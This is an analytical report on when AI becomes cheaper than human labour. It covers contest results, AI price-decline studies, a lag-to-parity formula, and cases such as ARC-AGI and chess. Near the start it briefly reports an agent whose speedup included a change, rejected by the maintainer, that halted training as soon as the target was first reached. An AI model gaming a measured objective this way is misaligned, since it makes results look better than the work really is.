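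These results depend heavily on the assumed cost of the human work needed for a 1% speedup. At $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. METR thinks its estimate of the human effort is probably too low. One contestant mentioned about 500 hours of general thinking and discussion over a year in which he set 18 records, or about 28 hours per record. Contestants reported an average of 24 hours for the contributions they described, so counting this extra time would roughly double the cost of his work and make the agents look better.

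METR also left out the contestants' spending on chips, which was only $3,000 to $4,000 each across all of their records. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most of the agents' runs. METR had given each agent constant access to 32 chips, which it considers wasteful. But it doubts that cheaper experiments would change the horizons much, because the agents had mostly stopped finding improvements.

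Some of the agents' speedup would also be useless to the project. The contest's maintainer would accept changes that account for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One change he rejected stopped training as soon as the model first reached the target.

The agents' slowing progress explains why a firm would gain little from running a good agent twice. If an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, a second run will mostly look for improvements that the first has already made. METR (2026), in a separate note on ways to measure ability, describes the same pattern more generally, with agents tending to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. A single ratio of AI cost to human cost can therefore be misleading for open-ended work, because which worker is cheaper depends on how good a result the employer wants.

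### Why a company's AI bill isn't a cost per task

In April 2026, reports spread that AI had become more expensive than employees. They trace back to Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026), which reported Bryan Catanzaro's remark that computing costs his team at Nvidia far more than its employees do. Axios also cited a report by the technology news site The Information that Uber's chief technology officer had already used up the company's AI budget for 2026. The third example was the head of the start-up Swan AI, who had boasted on LinkedIn about the size of his Anthropic bill.

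Axios gave no dollar figures for any of the three companies and didn't compare the cost of any task. Others then repeated the claim in a stronger form. Shibu (2026), in *Nvidia VP Says AI Costs ‘Far’ More Than Human Employees*, wrote that computing on Catanzaro's team costs more than "the employees using it, making AI more expensive than human labor". The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because employees can't replace the computing that the team needs to develop models, whatever their wage. Similarly, an airline that spends more on fuel than on pilots couldn't save money by hiring more pilots and buying less fuel.

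Uber's case is closer to a comparison with labor, because TechSpot attributes the overspending to AI coding tools, which do work that programmers would otherwise do. But a budget can run out early either because each task costs more than expected or because people hand over more tasks than planned. Suppose a firm budgets $1 million for the year, enough for 100,000 tasks at $10 each, and its programmers hand over all 100,000 by the end of April. Each task still costs $10. If a programmer would have charged $70 for it, the firm has saved $6 million in four months, provided the work was correct and worth doing.

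The same problem arises with the only specific amount in these reports. Tech Brew's *AI is so expensive that humans look cheap again* (2026) mentions a monthly Claude bill of $113,000. That would pay for about 14 full-time employees at the average US private-sector cost of $54 an hour, if each works 1,800 hours a year. The bill is high compared with the cost of employees only if the company gets less than about 14 people's work for it.

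A firm-level comparison would have to measure spending and output together. If AI multiplies the output of a firm's existing staff by *m*, the cost per unit of output falls as long as

AI bill < (m − 1) × cost of the staff

If the staff produce twice as much with AI, the firm can spend as much on AI as on its employees before its cost per unit rises. If they produce four times as much, it can spend three times as much. A firm can therefore spend more on AI than on its payroll and still lower its cost per unit.

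A believable value for *m* is hard to find. METR cites self-reported estimates of about 4 from Anthropic staff and about 2 from its own survey, and says that both were reported with strong cautions. Anthropic has also reported that its Mythos model multiplied the amount of code its staff merge by eight, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. None of these estimates includes the amount spent on AI, and the reports about Nvidia and Uber give spending but not output, so combining them would mean using one firm's productivity to judge another firm's costs.

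### Which tasks AI already does for less

AI is already cheaper than people for many short, well-specified tasks where a person or a program can check the result quickly. These include the school and competition mathematics in the study by Erol and colleagues, software tasks well within an agent's time horizon, and optimisation tasks with small budgets, at least for the two or three best agents in METR's test. For office tasks, AI's cost advantage is modest once an expert reviews everything, and it varies by occupation because in some occupations every model has a low win rate.

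AI is not cheaper for most freelance projects, because even Fable 5 failed at about 84% of them within its spending limit. People are also still cheaper for long optimisation efforts, although METR didn't test any model newer than Opus 4.8.

The effect of task length is less clear. Agents' success falls with length in METR's software tasks and in the office tasks, but the Center for AI Safety reports that it doesn't in the freelance projects. Current models can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, yet they finish in minutes some artwork that would take a person hours. Task length is therefore a poor guide to cost parity outside software.

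Much paid work has no measured comparison. The office study excludes physical work and tasks that require talking to other people, using a company's own software or relying on unwritten knowledge. The freelance study excludes tutoring, project management and anything else that involves working with a client or a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both studies are so self-contained that even a high score would not mean AI could automate a whole profession.

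The most common arrangement, a person working with AI throughout a task, is also largely unmeasured. The office study comes closest, but its expert can only accept the model's version or start again. Experts at work would often keep most of a good draft and correct the rest, which could cost much less than redoing it. METR would like to see an experiment that compares people with and without AI on the same problem, and warns that the combination can do worse than people alone. Such an experiment would show whether AI, as most firms now use it, makes a finished task cheaper, but not whether AI meets a definition that requires machines to do the work unaided.

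## How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

AI prices can change a lot within a year. To update a comparison of AI and human costs, a forecaster needs to know how the price of a fixed capability changes. That price is the lowest a buyer can pay for a stated level of performance on a given date.

### How researchers measure it

Researchers choose a score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models), find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit a trend to the prices. The models in this table are invented.

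| Released | Model | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | A | 76% | $1.00 |
| July 2025 | B | 61% | $0.02 |
| July 2025 | C | 75% | $0.40 |
| January 2026 | D | 83% | $0.10 |

The lowest price for a score of 75% falls tenfold in a year, from $1.00 in January 2025 to $0.40 in July 2025 and $0.10 in January 2026. For a score of 60%, model B also qualifies, and the lowest price falls fiftyfold in six months and then stays the same. Two researchers with the same data can therefore report very different rates if they choose different scores.

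The measured rate also depends on whether researchers track the price per token or per answer. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens to answer a question, while a newer one costs $2 per million but uses 20,000 tokens because it produces lengthy reasoning. The price per token has fallen by 80%, but the price of an answer has doubled from two cents to four.

The price of a fixed capability can also fall while the price per token rises, and a study of token prices alone would miss this. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach that score. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. Its tokens cost about three times as much, but reaching the score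 still became roughly three times cheaper in eight months.

### Estimates for the cheapest model

The highest published rates of decline are for the price per token. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier, Snodin and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2025) used about three years of results on six benchmarks. The price per token of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40x a year. Across all the scores tracked, the rate ranged from 9x to 900x a year. The fastest falls occurred in the most recent year, so it was unclear whether they would last. Epoch AI has since said that this study isn't ideal evidence, because it doesn't account for reasoning models and is probably unusually vulnerable to models trained on the test questions.

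Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole benchmark runs instead. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest token price available at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages. Using data from April 2024 to November 2025, they estimated how the price of a run changed over time for a given score, including only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

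| Benchmark | Annual fall in price | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 53 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32.2x | 13 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as 5x to 10x a year. The software result is so uncertain that the price may not have fallen at all. When they included every model, the three rates dropped to 3.8x, 7.0x and 1.6x. Many of the extra models were poor value on these tests, though customers may have chosen them for their speed or other skills. They also left out price rises for existing models, which they think mostly occur when cheap providers stop offering old models. Leaving these out is reasonable for measuring technical progress, but a firm whose software relied on one of those models would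 still have had to pay more.

The most recent estimate is higher. In *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13x a year. They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example in their summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, the cheapest way to score 75% on GPQA Diamond was an OpenAI reasoning model that cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. That is more than 80x a year, so the example is far from typical. Roodman and Bye also suggest that the 13x rate goes back to 2021, but the figures from before 2023 are extrapolated from the later trend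 and outside research, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing faster than the rate of Moore's*.

The two studies of whole answers have closer results than "5x to 10x" and "13x" suggest. Roodman and Bye report 16x to 19x a year for mathematics, which is within Gundlach and colleagues' interval for mathematics. They also report 7x to 10x for games, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't study.

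Both studies also found that some scores become cheaper much faster than others. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of a given score falls 75x a year just after a model first reaches it, but only 4.7x a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues found a fall of 31x a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7x for the lowest. Higher scores were usually reached more recently, so the two findings may reflect the same pattern. Prices may fall fastest at first because the first company to reach a score can briefly charge extra for it, until competitors catch up.

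### An estimate for the whole market

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, asks how prices have changed across all the models on sale, including expensive ones. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability scale, matched it to list prices per token, and calculated a hedonic index. Statisticians use hedonic indices for products such as computers, where a new model often costs about the same as the old one but is much better. The index subtracts the value of the improvement from the change in price:

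Price change at constant capability = change in average price − (extra price per unit of capability × gain in average capability)

From January 2025 to July 2026, the average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year. But the models improved so much that the price at constant capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or a factor of 1.7. Other ways of handling errors in the capability scale give annual declines by factors of between 1.4 and 2.4.

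An index that follows each model's own price from month to month falls by only 7% a year, because providers seldom cut the price of a model they already sell. Most of the saving so far has gone to customers who switch to new models. Half of the total fall in Zhu's main index came in just two months, February and September 2025, largely because DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data in February and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in September. The index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026.

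Averaging over the market only partly explains why Zhu's rate is much lower than 13x, since even the lowest price per token fell by only 1.6x a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and by 2.3x among those above the cutoff for the top quarter. The choice of models also affects the rate. For 56 models with usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, a simpler hedonic index fell about 7x in 2025, and more than 20x when Zhu gave heavily used models more weight.

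Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but the results are inconclusive. One version of the index rises by 36% a year from April 2025, another more than doubles each year from September 2025, and a third falls by 38% a year from March 2026. All three are compatible with no change. The main problem is that the data contain only one measurement of each model's token use per task, from the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. An earlier version of the paper reported a per-task trend, but Zhu has withdrawn it. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest for some score in Emberson and Roodman's study, so they can't be used to test the 13x figure.

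Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which means they fall by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 a year. If the models in each tier also improve, the price of a fixed capability falls faster than this.

| Study | What the buyer pays for | Period | Annual fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues, Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model with a given score | About three years | 9x to 900x |
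| Emberson and Roodman | Answers from the cheapest model with a given score | Since 2023 | 13x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run with a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5x to 10x |
| Zhu | Tokens at constant capability, averaged over the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7x |
| Du | Tokens from models in a given tier | 2020 to 2026 | 1.6x to 1.9x |

A price decline of 5x to 13x a year is probably the best estimate for a buyer who needs short answers to well-defined questions and always switches to the cheapest adequate model. It is too high for a firm that stays with one model or pays for the newest.

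### Why prices fall

Gundlach and colleagues divide the decline into three parts: hardware, competition and technical progress. They assume that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. To find the effect of competition, they look at open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, so their prices should be close to running costs. If prices for proprietary models fall faster, the difference presumably comes from shrinking profit margins. They attribute the rest of the decline to technical progress in the models and the software that runs them. The table applies this reasoning to their published rates, comparing all models with the open-weight ones.

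| Cause | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 1.43x | 1.43x |
| Better models and software | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| Competition | 1.15x | 2.5x |
| All three multiplied | 5.3x | 11.7x |

On these figures, technical progress is the largest cause in both cases, and competition explains most of the difference between the two benchmarks. The hardware assumption makes little difference. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, and using that figure would reduce the technical part for GPQA Diamond only from 3.2x to 3.1x. A bigger uncertainty is whether margins on open-weight models stayed constant. If the companies that run them also cut their margins, some of the 3.2x came from competition.

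Other evidence on the 3x figure is mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds it close to the rate of improvement in training efficiency, and gives it half the weight in a combined estimate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues compare it with a study of energy use that found a 3.1x improvement with hardware held constant, but that improvement took from 2023 to 2025, which is about 1.8x a year.

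Technical progress makes an answer cheaper in several ways:

- Developers train smaller models to match larger ones. In distillation, a large model writes out good solutions and a small one learns to imitate them. A model a tenth of the size needs roughly a tenth of the arithmetic for each token.
- Some models use only part of their network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues find that these "mixture-of-experts" models offer the best value among open-weight models at moderate and high levels of spending.
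- Providers run the same model more efficiently. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, which is faster than writing them one at a time.
- Models learn to reason more briefly. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially shorter between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

Appenzeller (2024), of the venture capital firm a16z, estimated that the price of a fixed capability falls tenfold each year. He attributed the fall partly to training models on far more text than developers once thought worthwhile. He expected some of the gains to run out. Quantization, for instance, saves computing by storing a model's numbers less precisely, and developers can't remove digits indefinitely.

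Subsidies affect how fast prices fall only if the subsidized share of costs changes. If providers always charge two-thirds of their costs, prices fall at the same rate as costs. If they charged the full cost in 2024 and two-thirds of it in 2026, investors funded part of the price decline, and prices could rise when the subsidy ends.

### Whether high running costs last

The price of the best available performance has risen, even as the price of a fixed capability has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the highest-scoring model on a benchmark rose by 3x to 18x a year, although their samples contain only five to seven such models per benchmark. Both trends can occur at once. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly higher score requires a hundred times as much computing, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved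 only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the price constant.

Toby Ord, whose hourly cost estimates suggest that more capable agents also cost more to run, argues that this burden will persist. Epoch AI replied to him in February 2026. His argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked:

1. Reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs.
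2. Users must therefore pay for longer outputs to get the benefit.
3. Developers can spread the cost of training over all users, but every use adds a new inference cost.
4. Progress that depends on reinforcement learning therefore brings lasting costs.

Epoch AI largely accepts the first three steps but disputes the fourth, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls by very roughly 5x to 10x a year. In its example, copying the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it. Two years later, the same job would cost $500 if the cost fell 10x a year, or $2,000 if it fell 5x a year. Ord's hourly costs don't show this effect, because every model he compared was among the best when it came out.

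Ord also argues, based on a chart OpenAI published with its o1 model, that reinforcement learning uses computing inefficiently. Using roughly 100 times more computing for inference raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At about half the rate of improvement, developers would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning (100 times 100) to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence because the chart has few data points and OpenAI removed the numbers from its computing axis. Newer training methods may also do better. In one study at a much smaller scale, an improved method gained more than twice as much as a standard one from the same increase in computing.

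Epoch AI's reply is convincing for a standard that stays fixed, such as preparing a correct tax return. It is less useful to someone who always needs the best model because, as Ord says, that person faces the new record price each time. Epoch AI also says the price decline might slow, because models below a certain size may never be good general agents however developers train them, and heavily distilled models seem more brittle.

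### When chips are scarce

Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications. A shortage can keep prices high even while costs fall. Suppose a provider can answer a million questions a day at a cost of one cent each, and customers will buy exactly a million answers a day at five cents each. A better method halves the cost and doubles the number of questions the provider can answer. If demand at five cents has also doubled, the provider can sell all two million answers a day at the same price.

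The supply of computing power is growing quickly. The same list reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6x. The larger figure takes account of memory and communication between chips, which also limit how fast a model can run. But developers also need chips for training, and their spending is growing quickly too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its annual spending is growing about 4x a year.

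Zhu's index did not fall in early 2026, which is weak evidence of a shortage. Seven months is a short period, and the margin of error allows for a fall of up to 17%. Another possible explanation is that few important cheap models came out in those months. The price of GPT-5.6 Luna shows that at least some capabilities were still becoming much cheaper in 2026.

### Whether an equal score means equal work

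All of these estimates assume that two models with the same score are equally useful. One reason to doubt this is contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. Suppose a large model from 2024 scores 70% through real ability, and a small model from 2026 scores 70% partly because the answers were in its training data. If the small model costs a hundredth as much, a study would record a hundredfold fall in price, even though nobody can buy the large model's ability at the lower price.

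Zhu tested how much contamination could affect the estimated fall in price. The capability scale relies on ten benchmarks to compare older models with newer ones. Six of them worked differently for models released in different years, which contamination would cause, though Zhu notes that there could be other causes. Removing the six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but it changed the distances between them and therefore the estimate of how much extra providers charge for a more capable model. The estimated annual fall in price dropped from 2.1x to 1.4x under one method, from 2.4x to 1.5x under another, and from 1.7x to 1.4x under Zhu's main method. The difference under the main method could be due to chance.

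Models can also do better on benchmarks than at work even if they haven't seen the questions. Developers may train for the kinds of problems in popular tests, which the Epoch AI report calls "benchmark-maxxing", according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. The newspaper adds that this alone can't explain the fall in prices. The problem is probably bigger for small distilled models, which often set the lowest price and which Epoch AI says tend to perform disproportionately well on benchmarks.

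Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on the organisation's own work in November 2026. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. So a top score doesn't guarantee acceptable work. Researchers would have to give the same paid tasks to an old, expensive model and a new, cheap one with the same score to find out whether the two do equally good work. Little data exists for this comparison so far. When Zhu assembled the benchmark scores, only 11 models had results on the OpenAI study's office tasks and 12 on the freelance projects.

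Even if scores measured ability perfectly, the cost of finished work would fall more slowly than the price of a fixed capability. In the earlier example of a firm whose agent writes reports, making tokens 13 times cheaper would lower the cost of a correct report only from $26.67 to $17.44.

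## How long cost parity takes after a first achievement

To estimate the lag to cost parity, forecasters need to know only what the first successful AI system costs per task, how fast that cost falls, and what a person costs for the same task.

### Deriving the lag

Let *C* be the cost per success of the first system that can do a task, *H* the human cost of the same task, and *r* the factor by which the AI cost falls each year. After *t* years the AI cost is *C* ÷ *r*^*t*. Parity arrives when this equals *H*, which means that *r*^*t* = *C*/*H*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

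Lag to parity = ln(C/H) ÷ ln(r) years

| First cost as a multiple of the human cost | Lag at r = 5 | Lag at r = 10 | Lag at r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 | 4.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 10,000 | 5.7 years | 4.0 years | 2.4 years |

Because the time to parity depends on the logarithm of the starting cost, errors in that cost have little effect. If the price falls tenfold a year, a starting cost twice as high as expected delays parity by less than four months. Errors in *r* matter more. If the price falls 1.7-fold a year, the rate Zhu found for the market as a whole, a system that starts at 100 times the human cost takes almost nine years to reach parity.

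If the first system to succeed already costs less than a person, the lag is zero. The formula then gives a negative number, which only means that the system could have cost more and still reached parity.

The lag between first achievement and cost parity grows if each new ability first appears at a higher price. Suppose that the tasks AI first manages in 2026 cost 10 times as much as a person, those it first manages in 2028 cost 100 times as much, and those it first manages in 2030 cost 1,000 times as much. If prices fall tenfold a year, the three groups reach parity in 2027, 2030 and 2033. The first achievements span four years, while the parity dates span six. If the starting multiple grows by a factor *g* each year and prices fall by a factor *r* each year, tasks that AI first manages a year later reach parity 1 + ln(g)/ln(r) years later.

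The formula also assumes that the whole cost falls at the same rate. Suppose a report costs $7,000 in tokens and $10 to check, and a person would charge $70 for the same report. If the cost of checking stays fixed, the token cost has to fall to $60, which takes 2.1 years if it falls tenfold a year. If the check costs $65, the token cost has to fall to $5, which takes 3.1 years. If the check costs $70 or more, cheaper tokens alone never bring parity.

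A definition that covers every task is met only when the last task reaches cost parity, and that task may not be the hardest one for AI. The figures in the next table are invented.

| Task | First achievement | First cost ÷ human cost | Annual fall in cost | Cost parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 2028 | 100 | 10x | 2030 |
| Proving theorems | 2034 | 0.5 | 10x | 2034 |
| Plumbing repairs | 2032 | 10 | 1.2x | 2044 |

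If these were the only tasks, AI would reach human level in 2034 under a definition based on ability alone and in 2044 under one with a cost-parity clause. Without the plumbing, the date would be 2034 under both. Legal research would still have a two-year lag, but it would reach parity before AI could prove the theorems. The clause therefore delays the milestone only if some task is still too expensive when AI masters the last one, and the delay is never longer than the longest lag of any single task. Prices are most likely to fall slowly where the work needs machinery, as with driverless taxis.

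### ARC-AGI-1: from $4,560 to $0.52

The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, ran a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on 100 unpublished puzzles (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). The model scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much computing.

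ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. The cost of o3 is less certain because OpenAI had not set a price for it. ARC Prize had to base its estimates on the prices of other models, and has changed them twice.

| Estimate | Cost per puzzle, cheaper run | Cost per puzzle, expensive run |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About $17 | About $3,000 |
| Spring 2025, at o1-pro prices | $200 | $20,000 to $30,000 |
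| December 2025, at o3-pro prices | $26 | $4,560 |

The $17 comes from Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, who noted that 400 public puzzles had cost $6,677. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports the increase from about $3,000 to possibly $30,000, while *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a paper on the next version of the test, gives $200 and $20,000. The model's answers and token count stayed the same throughout these revisions. ARC Prize's page still mixes two sets of prices. It lists the cheaper run on the public puzzles at $167 per puzzle, but that run would cost about $22 per puzzle at the o3-pro price of $80 per million tokens.

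Later models reached the same scores at a much lower cost. The forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at $0.49 a puzzle in November 2025, and that a preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 87.5% at probably about $44. In early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. ARC Prize verified that result.

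The length of the lag depends on the required score:

- At about 75%, the cost fell from $26 to $0.49 in 11 months. If it fell steadily, it passed the human cost of $5 after four or five months.
- At 87.5%, the first cost was 912 times the human cost. Deep Think was probably still about nine times too expensive after 11 months, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was well below $5 after about 14. Parity therefore seems to have taken about a year.
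- At 98%, there may have been no lag. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that two people who attempted the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. If Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to do as well as they did, it did so at about a tenth of the human cost.

The repricing makes little difference to the first of these lags, raising the estimate only to about seven months. If the cheaper run cost $200 a puzzle, the starting gap was much larger, but the price must also have fallen much faster to reach $0.49 in November 2025, and these two effects mostly cancel out.

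A forecaster who used the formula in December 2024 would have greatly overestimated how long the 87.5% score would take to reach cost parity. At a decline of 5x to 10x a year, a 912-fold gap takes 3.0 to 4.2 years to close, but the cost fell from $4,560 to $0.52, a rate of more than 2,000x a year. The expensive run was probably easy to undercut because o3 had gained its last 12 points by making about 170 times as many attempts. ARC Prize came closer without a formula, predicting that such systems would compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline".

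The human cost is also open to dispute. The Decoder (2025) gives about $17 a puzzle for ARC Prize's human panel on the harder ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that participants earned $5 a puzzle plus an attendance fee of $115 to $150, so someone who solved ten puzzles would have cost $16.50 to $20 a puzzle. If $17 is also a fair estimate for ARC-AGI-1, the lag at 75% shrinks to little more than a month.

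The o3 preview that made the first achievement was never for sale. OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version, and *ARC-AGI-2* reports that this version scored 53% at its medium setting. The puzzles are also unlike most paid work, since each takes minutes and has one correct answer that a computer can check for free. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and other developers have had a strong incentive to train for such a famous test. Costs may therefore fall much faster for these puzzles than for work that no company is specifically trying to automate.

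Newer models haven't always been cheaper. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% at $0.67 a puzzle on its lowest setting and 92.5% at $2.33 on its highest. Both costs are below the human cost, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored higher for less. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes that model's score of 97.5% as competitive with earlier leaders "though at slightly higher cost". Once a machine can do a task for far less than a human, developers may have little reason to reduce the cost further.

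### When the first success is already cheap

On ARC-AGI-2, AI may have become cheaper than people almost as soon as it matched the average participant's score. In early 2025, o3 solved only 4% of the puzzles, too few to count as a first achievement, at about $200 a puzzle. GPT-5.2 later solved 52.9% at $1.90 a puzzle, less than the $5 that participants earned for each one. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the average participant scored about 53%, roughly the same as GPT-5.2.

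That standard may be too low. According to the same post, participants had 90 minutes rather than a fixed number of puzzles, so they could earn more by skipping the hard ones. A person who tried every puzzle would presumably have scored higher. ARC Prize instead compares AI with the panel as a whole, whose score it counts as 100%. No model had reached that by 20 November 2026, when the highest score in ARC Prize's *Results* was 95.8%. By this standard, the first achievement has not happened yet, and it may well be cheap when it does.

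Published records can also make lags look shorter than they are. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. A run of GPT-6 Astra that scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, cost about $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If a leaderboard leaves out such runs, readers won't see the first success until the cost has fallen below the limit, so they will miss the start of the lag.

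### Chess: from a supercomputer to a PC

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 purpose-built chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It examined about 200 million positions a second. In late 2006, a commercial program called Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, on an ordinary PC with two processors. It examined only about 8 million positions a second, but better software made up for the slower search.

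Cost parity probably took much less than the nine and a half years between the matches, because a PC costs far less than a chess player. If a machine like Deep Blue cost $10 million and ran day and night for five years, it would cost about $228 an hour, only 2.3 times as much as a grandmaster who charges $100 an hour to analyse games. A $3,000 PC with the same lifetime costs about seven cents an hour. If the hourly cost fell steadily from the first figure to the second between the matches, it fell by a factor of about 2.4 a year and would have reached the grandmaster's rate in about one year.

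However, this assumes that somebody would have kept the machine in use. IBM retired Deep Blue after the match. Divided among the match's six games, the $10 million comes to about $1.7 million per game, more than the $1.1 million prize fund for the entire match. The cost per game therefore depends as much on demand for chess computers as on the technology.

The dates are uncertain too. Kasparov drew two matches in 2003 against programs running on small multi-processor machines, so programs on near-ordinary hardware may have been as strong as Deep Blue several years before 2006. Six games are also weak evidence of equal strength, and Kramnik lost one of his by overlooking a checkmate on the next move. The human cost is even harder to estimate because world champions don't earn an hourly wage for playing chess.

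### The superhuman coder

Some forecasters estimate the time between an ability and its affordable version directly. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, did so for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Together with professional forecasters from a company called FutureSearch, they estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". An AI system meets their definition if:

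- the company could run "with 5% of their compute budget 30x as many agents" as it has human research engineers;
- each agent, on average, finishes the coding tasks in AI research in a thirtieth of the time that the company's best engineer needs;
- the agents can do tasks in any human researcher's area of expertise.

The coding tasks include implementing experiments but not choosing which experiments to run. The 5% is roughly the share of computing that Lifland and Jurkovic expect companies to spend on automating research by that time.

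This condition limits cost to a share of the company's computing budget and doesn't depend on wages. Suppose a company has 1,000 research engineers who each cost $1 million a year, and it spends $20 billion a year on computing. To meet the condition, it must run 30,000 agents on 5% of that budget, or $1 billion, which allows about $33,000 a year for each agent. Each agent does as much in a year as the best engineer would in 30, so a year's worth of engineering must cost about $1,100. That is 1/900 of what an engineer costs, even if every engineer is as good as the best one. If the company doubled its computing budget, the agents could cost twice as much and still meet the condition, with the same model and the same pay for engineers.

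In one of their two models, Lifland and Jurkovic treat cost parity as a stage on the way to a superhuman coder. They forecast a series of increasingly difficult milestones, and even the early ones require AI to work "at the same cost and speed as humans". The last named step, the cost-and-speed gap, is the time it takes to get from human cost and speed to 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast.

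| Forecaster | Median size of the gap | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 6.9 months | 1 to 48 months |
| Jurkovic | 6 months | 1 to 36 months |
| FutureSearch | 13.5 months | 4.5 to 36 months |

Lifland's figure comes from the same arithmetic as the lag formula. A thirtyfold fall in cost takes about 1.5 years at 10x a year and a little over four months at 10,000x a year. He based this range on Epoch AI's token prices, which had fallen by a median of 50x a year, and on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which costs had briefly fallen at a rate of about 1,000x a year. FutureSearch also considered the possibility that cost and speed would have to improve separately. The total improvement would then be 30 × 30 = 900, which takes about three years at 10x a year, but the forecasters thought this too conservative.

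Lifland and Jurkovic reduced the gap to 4 months in their other model, which extends METR's time horizons. METR's agents were perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper than people on average, and about 5 times faster, so part of the improvement had already happened.

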